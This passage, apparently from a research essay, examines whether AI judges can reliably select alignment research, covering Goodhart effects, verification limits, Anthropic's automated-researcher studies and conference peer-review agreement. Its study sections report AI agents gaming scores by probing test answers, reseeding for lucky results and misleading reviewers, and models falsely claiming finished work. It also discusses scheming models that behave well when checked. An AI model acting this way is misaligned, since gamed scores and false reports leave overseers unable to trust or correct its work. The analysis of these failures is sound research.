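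*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. A heavier tail means that extreme values are much more common. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of proposals scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all proposals as the threshold rises. If the tails of the errors are light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality above the threshold grows without bound.

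Kwa and colleagues also checked two reward models for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 texts from a chatbot were roughly normally distributed, and so were one model's scores for random strings. The other model's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. These results are mildly reassuring about those reward models, though the optimistic theorem also requires independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. The results are weak evidence about long research proposals, where a judge has far more room to be badly wrong.

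Capping the scores would rule out enormous errors, but the judge might then give many bad proposals the top score. Iyengar shows that, as n grows, the chance that the winner is correct approaches the share of top-scoring answers that are correct. A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to that share.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the measure is the judge's approval, and optimisation pressure means selecting work, or training whatever produces it, to win that approval.

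Gao and colleagues ran the standard experiment on this in 2022. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for the truth and trained smaller ones, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons. They then generated many answers to each request, kept the answer that the small model scored highest, and looked up its score from the large one. As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell. The fitted curve was

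true gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The constants α and β depend on the judge. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond d = α/β selection does worse than picking an answer at random. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with values up to 60,000. The peak gain was higher for larger judges and for judges with more training data.

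Normally distributed, independent errors can't produce a fall, so something else was going wrong. Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. *Regressional* Goodhart is the selection of lucky errors, as in the calculation above. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches work unlike anything the judge learned from. For example, a judge that learned that longer answers are better may keep favoring length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart caused most of the fall. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when the judge rewards something that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it, so producing more of it doesn't improve the work. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when the producer deliberately manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold once models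 could.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how a judge improves with more training data. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and up to 8,192 answers to each request, and varied the judge's training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain that selection could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although for the smallest judge a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

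Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. In their simplified model, where the answers' qualities are independent, selection can't gain more than about √(2 ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations, however many answers the system generates. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only about 40%. People without research training could make the roughly 50,000 comparisons behind InstructGPT. Only experienced researchers can compare alignment proposals, so there will be fewer comparisons, and a judge trained on them may stop improving the selection well before the millionth proposal.

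### More ways to look good than to be good

Some readers of Leike's 2022 post thought selection for approval was hopeless for a more basic reason. One commenter considered the 2^10,000 possible texts of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2^1,000 are coherent English, 2^200 of those look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A random promising-looking proposal would then be correct with probability 2^−100. Choosing the most promising-looking one wouldn't help, because the remaining 100 bits of selection have to be for correctness.

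The numbers were invented, and the commenter accepted that longer scrutiny would shrink the set of persuasive proposals. The commenter later guessed that 2^300 proposals would pass in a training loop but only 2^150 would survive five years of thought by Paul Christiano. The commenter thought the core point still held, because almost all the proposals that remained persuasive would be wrong.

Wentworth made the argument without numbers. Among all possible ten-page documents, those that must both look good and be good have to meet one more complicated requirement than those that only have to look good. In a space with so many dimensions, each additional complicated requirement shrinks the set exponentially.

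Christiano replied that this argument applies equally to people. If a person tries to write something that looks like good alignment work, the same count implies that almost all the possible results are persuasive and bad. He thought it more useful to imagine delegating the work to a sociopath, who would obviously find it easier to fool the reviewer than to do the research if the evaluation were short. But Christiano expected that, depending on the kind of work, doing good work would rapidly become easier than fooling the reviewer in a long evaluation with well-informed critics pointing out holes.

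Wentworth answered that people can judge a proposal by more than the finished document. Someone writing their own proposal can observe the thinking that produced it and trust that process. They can also lay out their reasoning for readers, and people find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. An AI system may think so differently from people that inventing reasoning they can follow is easier for it than actually reasoning that way.

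Christiano objected mainly that the count seems to make evaluation no easier than generation unless the evaluator is almost perfect, a conclusion he found obviously wrong. The exchange ended with Wentworth agreeing that they had found the crux of their disagreement.

Christiano seems right that counting the sound and unsound proposals that would persuade the judge settles very little. That count would give the share of sound proposals only if a system picked at random from everything persuasive, and no system does. The result depends on how often a particular system writes persuasive nonsense compared with sound proposals. Choosing the best of a million proposals can make any particular one at most a million times more likely, which is about 20 bits of selection. If a system would write a certain fallacy only once in 2^100 attempts, the judge will almost certainly never see it.

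Wentworth's worry is more serious when the judge's approval is used for training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection does, and each step builds on the one before. A system trained on approval for long enough could end up producing mostly proposals from the persuasive set, including some that no person would have thought of. Another commenter suggested avoiding this by training the system to imitate existing alignment research, which should leave reviewers no worse off than with human authors. Leike's plan uses approval for both selection and training, so the 20-bit limit doesn't protect it.

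Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formally model a related danger in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They find that an agent optimising an objective over a very large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. As in the forum argument, the danger depends on how much information the objective carries about what people actually want.

### Experiments with imperfect checks

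*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate verifier, which is rare in practice. Stroebl and colleagues dropped that assumption. They had language models write short programs, accepted any program that passed a benchmark's original tests, and then ran a much more thorough set of hidden tests. One accepted program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

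A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were false successes like this one. Even with unlimited attempts, some models' accepted programs would be correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study. So a research manager can't assume that a judge who does well on one system's proposals will do equally well on another's. But on three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that judges were more likely to accept a wrong program if a more capable model had written it. For judges that give scores, he traced this to the score they required for acceptance. A stronger model's accepted programs can still be right more often, because it writes fewer wrong ones.

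Stroebl and colleagues also asked when to stop trying. They gave a correct program a score of 1 and a wrong program that passed a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even though extra attempts carried no penalty themselves. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. This is because models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard ones, on which a pass is more likely to be false. The same should be true of research. If a team rejects 10,000 solutions to a problem and then accepts the next one, it has more reason to doubt that solution than if it had accepted the first.

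These programs had correct answers and fairly good tests, and the models are now old. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but false acceptances would still limit how much resampling could help.

A large set of proposals may contain a good one that the judge fails to pick. In data that Iyengar reanalysed, a small Llama model given enough samples produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the MATH problems, but the most common answer was correct only about 43% of the time. Brown, Juravsky, Ehrlich and colleagues (2024), who collected the data for *Large Language Monkeys*, found many problems for which the correct answer appeared only rarely among 10,000 samples, and a majority vote will usually miss such answers. An original solution to an alignment problem would probably also be rare among samples, so choosing the answer that many copies of a system agree on is a poor way to find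 one.

A million samples from one system also contain fewer than a million independent ideas. The Llama model solved an average MATH problem 27% of the time. Ten attempts per problem solved 61% of the problems, rather than the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. A second model, Gemma-7B, mostly failed on the same ones.

Iyengar also proposes a method for dividing a budget between generating attempts and checking them. It uses a small pilot with known answers to estimate how often the generator is right and how often the judge accepts wrong answers. On seven benchmarks, the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division, while every fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one benchmark.

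Alignment researchers would need known answers too, and many more of them if good proposals are rare. To be 95% confident that a judge accepts fewer than one unsound proposal in a million, they would have to see it reject every one of about three million proposals that they know are unsound. They could produce these easily by planting flaws in sound work, but this would test the judge only on flaws that somebody had thought to plant.

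## Which alignment research can be checked

Researchers can measure a judge's error rate only on work whose quality they already know. Some parts of alignment research produce plenty of such work, and others produce almost none. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith ranks kinds of research by the feedback an evaluator can get and uses the ranking to argue which parts people should hand over to AI systems first.

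### Scores, experiments and arguments

The easiest work to evaluate is what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research, which is judged mainly by whether an agreed score improved. Much research on making AI more capable is like this. So is some alignment research, such as work to reduce how often a model flatters its users or cheats on coding tasks.

Normal science is harder to evaluate because it raises fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, what the result means and what to try next. Scientists still have a good record of reaching agreement on these questions. Carlsmith's explanation is that experiments keep supplying data that wrong hypotheses fail to fit, and that people are fairly good at checking mathematics, even without a computer. Fields that lack one of these advantages tend to struggle. For example, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and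 theoretical physicists find it hard to settle disputes that have no testable consequences.

Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science. For example, researchers have fine-tuned language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned, and have tested whether auditing techniques can detect hidden objectives in a model. These researchers have some advantages over neuroscientists, because they have access to everything inside the model and their experiments run at the speed of a computer. The experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities research, although this would change if researchers had to vary pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

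Experiments and formal methods don't help much in conceptual research, so evaluators have to think, argue and come to a view. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. His examples from alignment include threat models, proposals for supervising systems that don't exist yet, attempts to define agency, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

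Whether research counts as conceptual here depends on how people can evaluate it, not on how much conceptual thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. A subject can also change category. Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to hide its real aims, used to be a topic for theorists, but researchers can now test parts of the theory on actual models. The timing of a test matters because somebody may have to make a decision before the test is available.

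Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research. He notes that analytic philosophers often agree on which papers are good while disagreeing about the answers. That might be enough to train an AI system to work at the level of the best philosophers, but he still sees it as a reason for pessimism. This is a serious problem for safety decisions, because selecting excellent papers won't show anyone whether to deploy a system if the field can't agree on whether the papers' conclusions are true.

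Wentworth thought Carlsmith was underrating the conceptual work in ordinary science. When he looked up how long certain neurotransmitters (chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells) take to be reabsorbed after release, he found one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. He thought one measurement rested on an unstated and incorrect assumption, apparently that a chemical has been reabsorbed once it has left the gap between the cells. He expected that some of Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment research also don't measure what the researchers think they do.

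Carlsmith answered that somebody needs a conceptual insight to suggest such an explanation, but experiments can then test it. Wentworth replied that this works only when somebody makes the suggestion. If he asks an AI system whether a paper is missing a key idea, he can usually check an idea it names, but he can't check an answer that nothing is missing. Carlsmith pointed out that capabilities researchers face the same difficulty, so it gives no special reason to expect alignment to fall behind. That is a reasonable answer about the relative speed of the two fields, but it doesn't help a team that has to know whether its honesty test measures honesty.

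### Judging the work or the worker

Carlsmith separates output-focused from process-focused evaluation because an evaluator who can't judge a piece of work directly may still know something about where it came from. A reader can judge a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by looking at the reputations of the professors who wrote it and at how it was reviewed.

In practice people mix the two. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective also assumes that this suspect couldn't invent such a good story, which would be wrong if the suspect were a superintelligence. Similarly, a manager's code review might catch every innocent mistake but miss the bugs an employee deliberately hid. The review is good enough if the manager has reason to trust the employee.

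Reviewers of human research usually have this kind of reason, because they know that most of their colleagues are trying to do good work. They have less reason to assume this of AI systems, so they need to be better at judging the output. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

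Carlsmith describes two main ways of getting better evidence about the process. The first is to study how a model's behaviour generalises from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on level 1, see how well it does on level 2, and use the result to predict its performance on level 3. The second is transparency, meaning methods for finding out what a model is thinking or trying to do. If researchers could tell that a model was honestly doing its best, they would have good evidence about work they couldn't follow.

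A scheming model could behave well on levels 1 and 2 because it knows that people can check them. The method therefore depends on detecting or preventing scheming. Even without scheming, the step from level 2 to level 3 is an extrapolation.

Both methods rely on experiments, so Carlsmith wants to automate empirical alignment research first. Automated researchers could run a huge number of studies of generalisation, transparency and oversight, and people could use the results to decide how far to trust AI systems with conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances, though he accepts that the safety case for it would be partly conceptual.

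### Nine copies of Claude and one score

Anthropic's two 2026 studies of automated alignment researchers are the best evidence so far on the most easily checked alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose a problem called weak-to-strong supervision for the April study, which they describe in the technical report *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. In this problem, a small, weak model teaches a larger, stronger one. The teacher makes many mistakes, and the aim is to train the student to use its full abilities instead of copying those mistakes. The setup represents people supervising a future AI system that knows more than they do.

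The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

The best possible accuracy is the student's accuracy after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the student would get 80% after training on correct answers. If the student gets 65% after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered 5 of the 20 missing percentage points, so the PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

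The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days. Each copy had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, and a remote server returned the PGR of each submission. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

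The copies' performance depended heavily on how they were organised. Without different starting directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, although they still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline, according to Anthropic. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing. Without that workflow, they tended to test an idea in a small experiment before committing to a full training run.

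The two scores allow only a rough comparison between Claude and the researchers. The researchers tuned published methods, while Claude was free to invent new ones and spent far more hours on the task. Claude could also submit as often as it liked, so it was effectively choosing methods by their scores on the test set. The score of 0.97 therefore overestimates, by an unknown amount, how well the methods would do on fresh data.

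Transfer to other tasks is a better test. Wen and colleagues applied two of Claude's methods to judging answers in mathematics and coding, allowing themselves to adjust only the settings. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding, because it relied on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much poorer for code.

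The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the most effective one, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78 and was not the leading method, which nobody seems to have tried at that scale. The researchers suspect they set up the trial poorly. Even so, it offers no evidence that a high PGR on small models leads to improvement in a real product.

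Claude also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics it noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher.
- In coding it ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked. It also worked out which model had written each program and which models tended to be right.
- It trained the same method many times with different random seeds, kept the luckiest result and used that model to train the next one.
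- It changed its answer to a single test question and watched whether the PGR rose or fell, which revealed the correct answer. It did this for the five questions it was least sure about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, Claude found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks. However, some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on the harder questions set aside to test generalisation, because those questions contained the same patterns, so a separate test set may not expose such shortcuts. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on completely new datasets.

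The study offers some direct support for Leike, who is one of its authors. The researchers report that understanding and verifying Claude's solutions took them far less time than coming up with those solutions would have. But they didn't measure the times, and they already knew from the server which methods worked. They also expect that optimising for scores alone will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify.

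### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August, Chen and colleagues moved from a single score to ten sets of benchmarks, one for each type of failure. The failures were deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching in parallel for a way to train the problem out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

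Drawing on the April results, Chen and colleagues had the agents submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, and never showed them the test questions. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure in different ways. A separate evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new model had closed on each benchmark, and took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on another would score 40%, but one that closed 64% and 0% would score zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

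Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the paper. These requirements help people understand the method later and stop the agent from inventing a justification afterwards.

The methods passed several tests that the agents had not optimised for. On a hidden benchmark, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the original model. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The methods also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit that converses with a model to try to provoke misbehaviour. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods optimised on only one didn't generalise.

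For a human baseline, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

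The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test an idea and improve it, whereas the AI result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores and is therefore biased upwards. The researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field. The comparison still shows that an untested idea from an experienced researcher is usually worse than the winner of a long, cheap search. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 Anthropic pays its human researchers.

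Another part of the study bears more directly on research taste. Thirty new runs started from a human idea, and thirty others had no assigned direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's choice of starting point added nothing measurable on these problems. That isn't surprising when each idea takes half an hour to test, but it would be risky to conclude the same about research directions that take a year.

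An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score, in ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. These numbers include only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating.

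In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score, so the audit could no longer serve as an independent test.

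The value of the August results depends on how well the benchmarks measure the failures. Language models grade some of the benchmarks and can make mistakes, so the paper's reference to pre-specified evaluations is more accurate than Anthropic's statement in its blog version of the study that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that the methods may damage abilities they didn't measure.

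### A day to find a sign error

Mathematics is a useful example of checking because nobody disputes its standard of correctness. OpenAI's October results on 372 problems filled 722 manuscripts, and the company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error led to the withdrawals. The Xena Project, a blog on formal mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code.

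A proof checker would reject a sign error, but more than half of the papers came without code it could check, so they needed human readers. Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) were withdrawn, but that figure reflects only the errors people noticed within a day and isn't an estimate of the total number of errors.

Still, mathematics is about as good as any field at correcting errors. Mathematicians agree on what a sign error is, anyone who spots one can show it to others, and the authors lose almost nothing by withdrawing the paper. When an alignment benchmark measures the wrong thing, there is no equally clear error to point to. Two researchers can rerun it, get the same number and still disagree about whether the model is honest.

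### When the decisive test is deployment

Alignment researchers have to rely on proxies because nobody can safely test a powerful AI system by giving it a real opportunity to do harm. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this also prevents the field from recovering from mistakes the way other fields do.

Scientists have often shared mistaken beliefs, and science has progressed anyway because later work exposed the errors. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Psychologists have had more trouble correcting errors because their hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, researchers may discover that a safety assessment was overconfident only when a deployed system does something catastrophic, and by then it could be too late to revise the assessment.

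Capabilities researchers also get things wrong and run into models that cheat and flatter. But when a training run fails because of a bug, they fix it and start again.

Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A new drug can be tested safely in a petri dish, but the result may not predict what the drug does in a body, and testing it directly on patients can kill them. People who want AI to make money have many options between these extremes, such as scoring a system on a simulated trading account, then on a real one, and then on the value of a whole company. Each step is more informative and riskier, but they can usually try again after a failure. Even a fuzzy task, such as writing a document on company culture, eventually affects profits.

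Griffin, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, worries that alignment has no such middle ground for superintelligent systems. The direct test is to deploy one and see whether a catastrophe follows, and the safest proxy is the approval of human evaluators, who have blind spots. He claims only that collecting the feedback isn't the dangerous part, not that it is safe to train a system to maximise profit.

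Even after a failure, people might not know what went wrong. Wentworth gives the example of a company whose product works only if each of 100 workers does their part correctly, and which can't afford to test the whole product repeatedly. If the product launches and fails, the worker who built one connector still doesn't know whether it was sound, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself. If a safety plan with many components failed, the cause could be similarly hard to find, even if people survived to investigate.

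Proxies can also go wrong in ways that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model can tell that it is being tested. Human researchers would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not check for it. So far, people have designed the important measures, including PGR. If AI agents start to design them too, a flaw in any measure will affect all the research that optimises it.

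Some failures may have no measure. Chen and colleagues note that a failure can be too new or too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a benchmark for it, and then become dangerous in a more capable successor. Other failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, so automated researchers could test far fewer ideas than they could with half-hour training runs. Progress on alignment might then slow relative to capabilities.

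How worrying this is depends largely on how much the next system differs from the last. Griffin calls this difference a crux, along with how much researchers have learned about superhuman models from experiments on current ones. If capabilities rise in small steps, developers can watch each system in use, and its failures will help them understand the next one. One reader of his post thought progress had so far been rapid but continuous, and found this reassuring.

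Evan Hubinger is less reassured. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he accepts that production models have already developed misaligned personas, or characters with bad aims, but points out that all the known ones were easy to recognise as misaligned. He regards this as the easy version of the problem. His point is stronger because researchers can only list the cases they have recognised. The record, including the August study, is good evidence that developers can find and reduce visible failures, but it provides much less information about failures that the available tests don't reveal.

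### Mathematics, cryptography or philosophy

Researchers who accept all of this can still disagree about how much alignment research can be checked. In the discussion of Leike's 2022 post, they argued about this by comparing alignment to other fields.

Christiano thought good work was obviously easier to recognise than to produce in mathematics, and also much easier in physics and computer science, even without formal statements to check. He thought the difference was small in fields where everything rests on complicated judgements. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle and thought its strands probably differed a lot in this respect.

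Wentworth believed that evaluation is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because those fields have robust formulations of their main concepts. Even in physics, in his view, it stops being easy when a phenomenon lacks such a formulation. Alignment researchers don't have these formulations for what they care about, and his own kind of research aims to find them. Christiano answered that people can also recognise a robust formulation much more easily than they can come up with one.

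Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used library of cryptographic software, doubted that people are good at recognising sound arguments. He thought the more likely danger was that researchers would convince one another too easily, since informal arguments often look good but contain hidden flaws. Formalising the argument only partly helps, because somebody still has to argue informally that the formal concepts match what people care about. And if researchers learn to distrust their intuitions and keep looking for flaws, they need a way to know when it is safe to stop and run the system. He cited the history of philosophy and cryptography in support.

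Christiano had no doubt that recognising a good cryptosystem is easier than designing one. He thought it was also easier to recognise an attack, a good formalism or a good argument that a formalism is inadequate than to come up with one, even though people often make mistakes. He also thought that many of Dai's cryptographic examples involved fairly obvious gaps, which people would have investigated if AI had made the work take little effort.

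Dai replied with the example of AES, the standard cipher for protecting data. Cryptographers spent decades learning what a good cipher has to withstand, including differential cryptanalysis, an attack that studies how small changes in the input affect the output. He guessed that designing AES with this knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much effort as acquiring it. He thought people still don't know how to recognise a good cipher, because nobody can prove that AES is secure. If they ever learn, he argued, finding a good cipher should be trivial compared with learning to recognise one.

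Christiano and Dai were partly talking about different kinds of effort. Christiano compared the effort of judging one more cipher with the effort of designing it, once cryptographers know what to look for. Dai also counted the effort of learning what to look for. Both can be right about cryptography. Dai's way of counting seems more relevant to alignment at present, because the field is still developing its standards, and much of that work is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Christiano's reply still matters if AI systems can propose standards and attacks that people can recognise as good, since that would also make it easier to learn what to look for.

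Dai thought that cryptography was in any case easier than alignment and that philosophy was the better comparison. A reader of Carlsmith's essay explained why philosophy is so much worse off than science. In every field, only some people can see early on, from indirect hints, which idea is right. In science they can keep gathering evidence until the rest have to give in, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers can't settle disputes this way, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others who agree.

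Wentworth's June 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces most of his disagreements with Christiano to one question, how easy it is to verify a solution. He thinks the main bottleneck in delegation is the person delegating, who often doesn't understand what they want or know what to pay attention to. His example is choosing the best fridge by his own long-term values. He couldn't write a test for that, and if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether it had made the right assumptions about his values. He put almost no probability on Christiano being right about verification, but he still saw a real chance that people will successfully outsource most alignment work.

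One reader replied that buyers with limited time don't need the best possible fridge, and that researching popular products mostly revealed clever features the reader would never have thought of. As with chairs, this argument supports delegation only where people can tolerate an undiscovered defect.

Another reader thought the examples of fridges and monitors were too far removed from alignment to settle the question. The closest available evidence is how well people resolve arguments about alignment, and both men had watched those arguments for years. This reader expected Christiano to concede that the level of disagreement was a problem, but to argue that superhuman AI debaters would reduce it.

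## How often experts agree when they judge research

Judgments of research quality have no known right answers to be checked against, but two groups of experts can judge the same work to see whether they agree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that worked separately.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike uses the 2021 results to support the claim that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He estimates that writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total, roughly a hundredth of the effort. The two committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and 94% of the time on which papers to highlight with a talk or a "spotlight". Leike calls this an incredibly high agreement rate.

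### How much of the 77% is chance

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, revisit the first experiment. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. The committees therefore agreed on 74% of the papers and split on the other 43.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The experiment covered 882 papers, and the committees didn't know that a second copy of each paper existed. They disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%) and agreed on the rest, which is the source of Leike's 77% figure.

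The conference rejects most submissions, so even committees that chose at random would often agree. If each accepts a share p of the papers at random, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% on average, so chance alone would give 64.9% agreement. The usual correction is

chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

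This measure is 0 for committees that agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 for committees that always agree. It was (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or about 0.345, for 2021 and about 0.33 for 2014, so the committees were roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Even 0.345 may be slightly too high. The 882 papers include 118 that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews, and these count as agreements although neither committee reached a decision on them. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out and finds 26.6% disagreement at an acceptance rate of 26.2%, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.31. But authors tend to withdraw papers with poor reviews, so both committees would probably have rejected most of the 118.

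Leike also compares the committees with the people who rate language-model outputs for OpenAI, who agree with one another 70–80% of the time. If the raters were choosing between two answers, chance agreement would be 50% and their chance-corrected agreement would be 0.4 to 0.6, higher than the committees'.

Reviewers agree clearly more often than they would by chance, but their agreement is modest. In 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 77% if both had chosen at random. Leike reasonably asks whether people would count it against automating alignment research if reviewers agreed only at chance level.

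There is little sign that this has changed. Huang used public review scores to simulate pairs of committees for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend. The true rate may be higher, because when Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it underestimated disagreement if each committee had four reviewers. Acceptance rates haven't changed much either. ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, accepted 26.6% of its 24,661 submissions this year, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would agree on 61% of them.

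### Picking the very best papers

Chance explains almost all of the 94% agreement. Nearly all papers get neither a talk nor a spotlight, so committees choosing at random would also have agreed about 94% of the time. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, with only three papers on both lists. Random lists of the same lengths would share about one. Of the 54 choices, 26 were papers that the other committee rejected outright.

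Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective. They used notes on which decisions were borderline from the area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviewers and recommend a decision. In the table, "improvement on chance" is the chance-corrected agreement as a percentage.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Improvement on chance | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject |
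|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 8% | 89% |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 25% | 63% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 35% | 51% |
| Actual decisions plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 35% | 43% |

The committees were worst at picking out the few excellent papers, which is a problem for a plan that depends on picking a few excellent ideas from a very large number. The comparison isn't perfect, because the conference also chooses highlights for their broad appeal, and Beygelzimer and colleagues think judging that may be more subjective than scoring a paper. The comparison also rests on a small number of top papers.

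### Borderline papers and missed flaws

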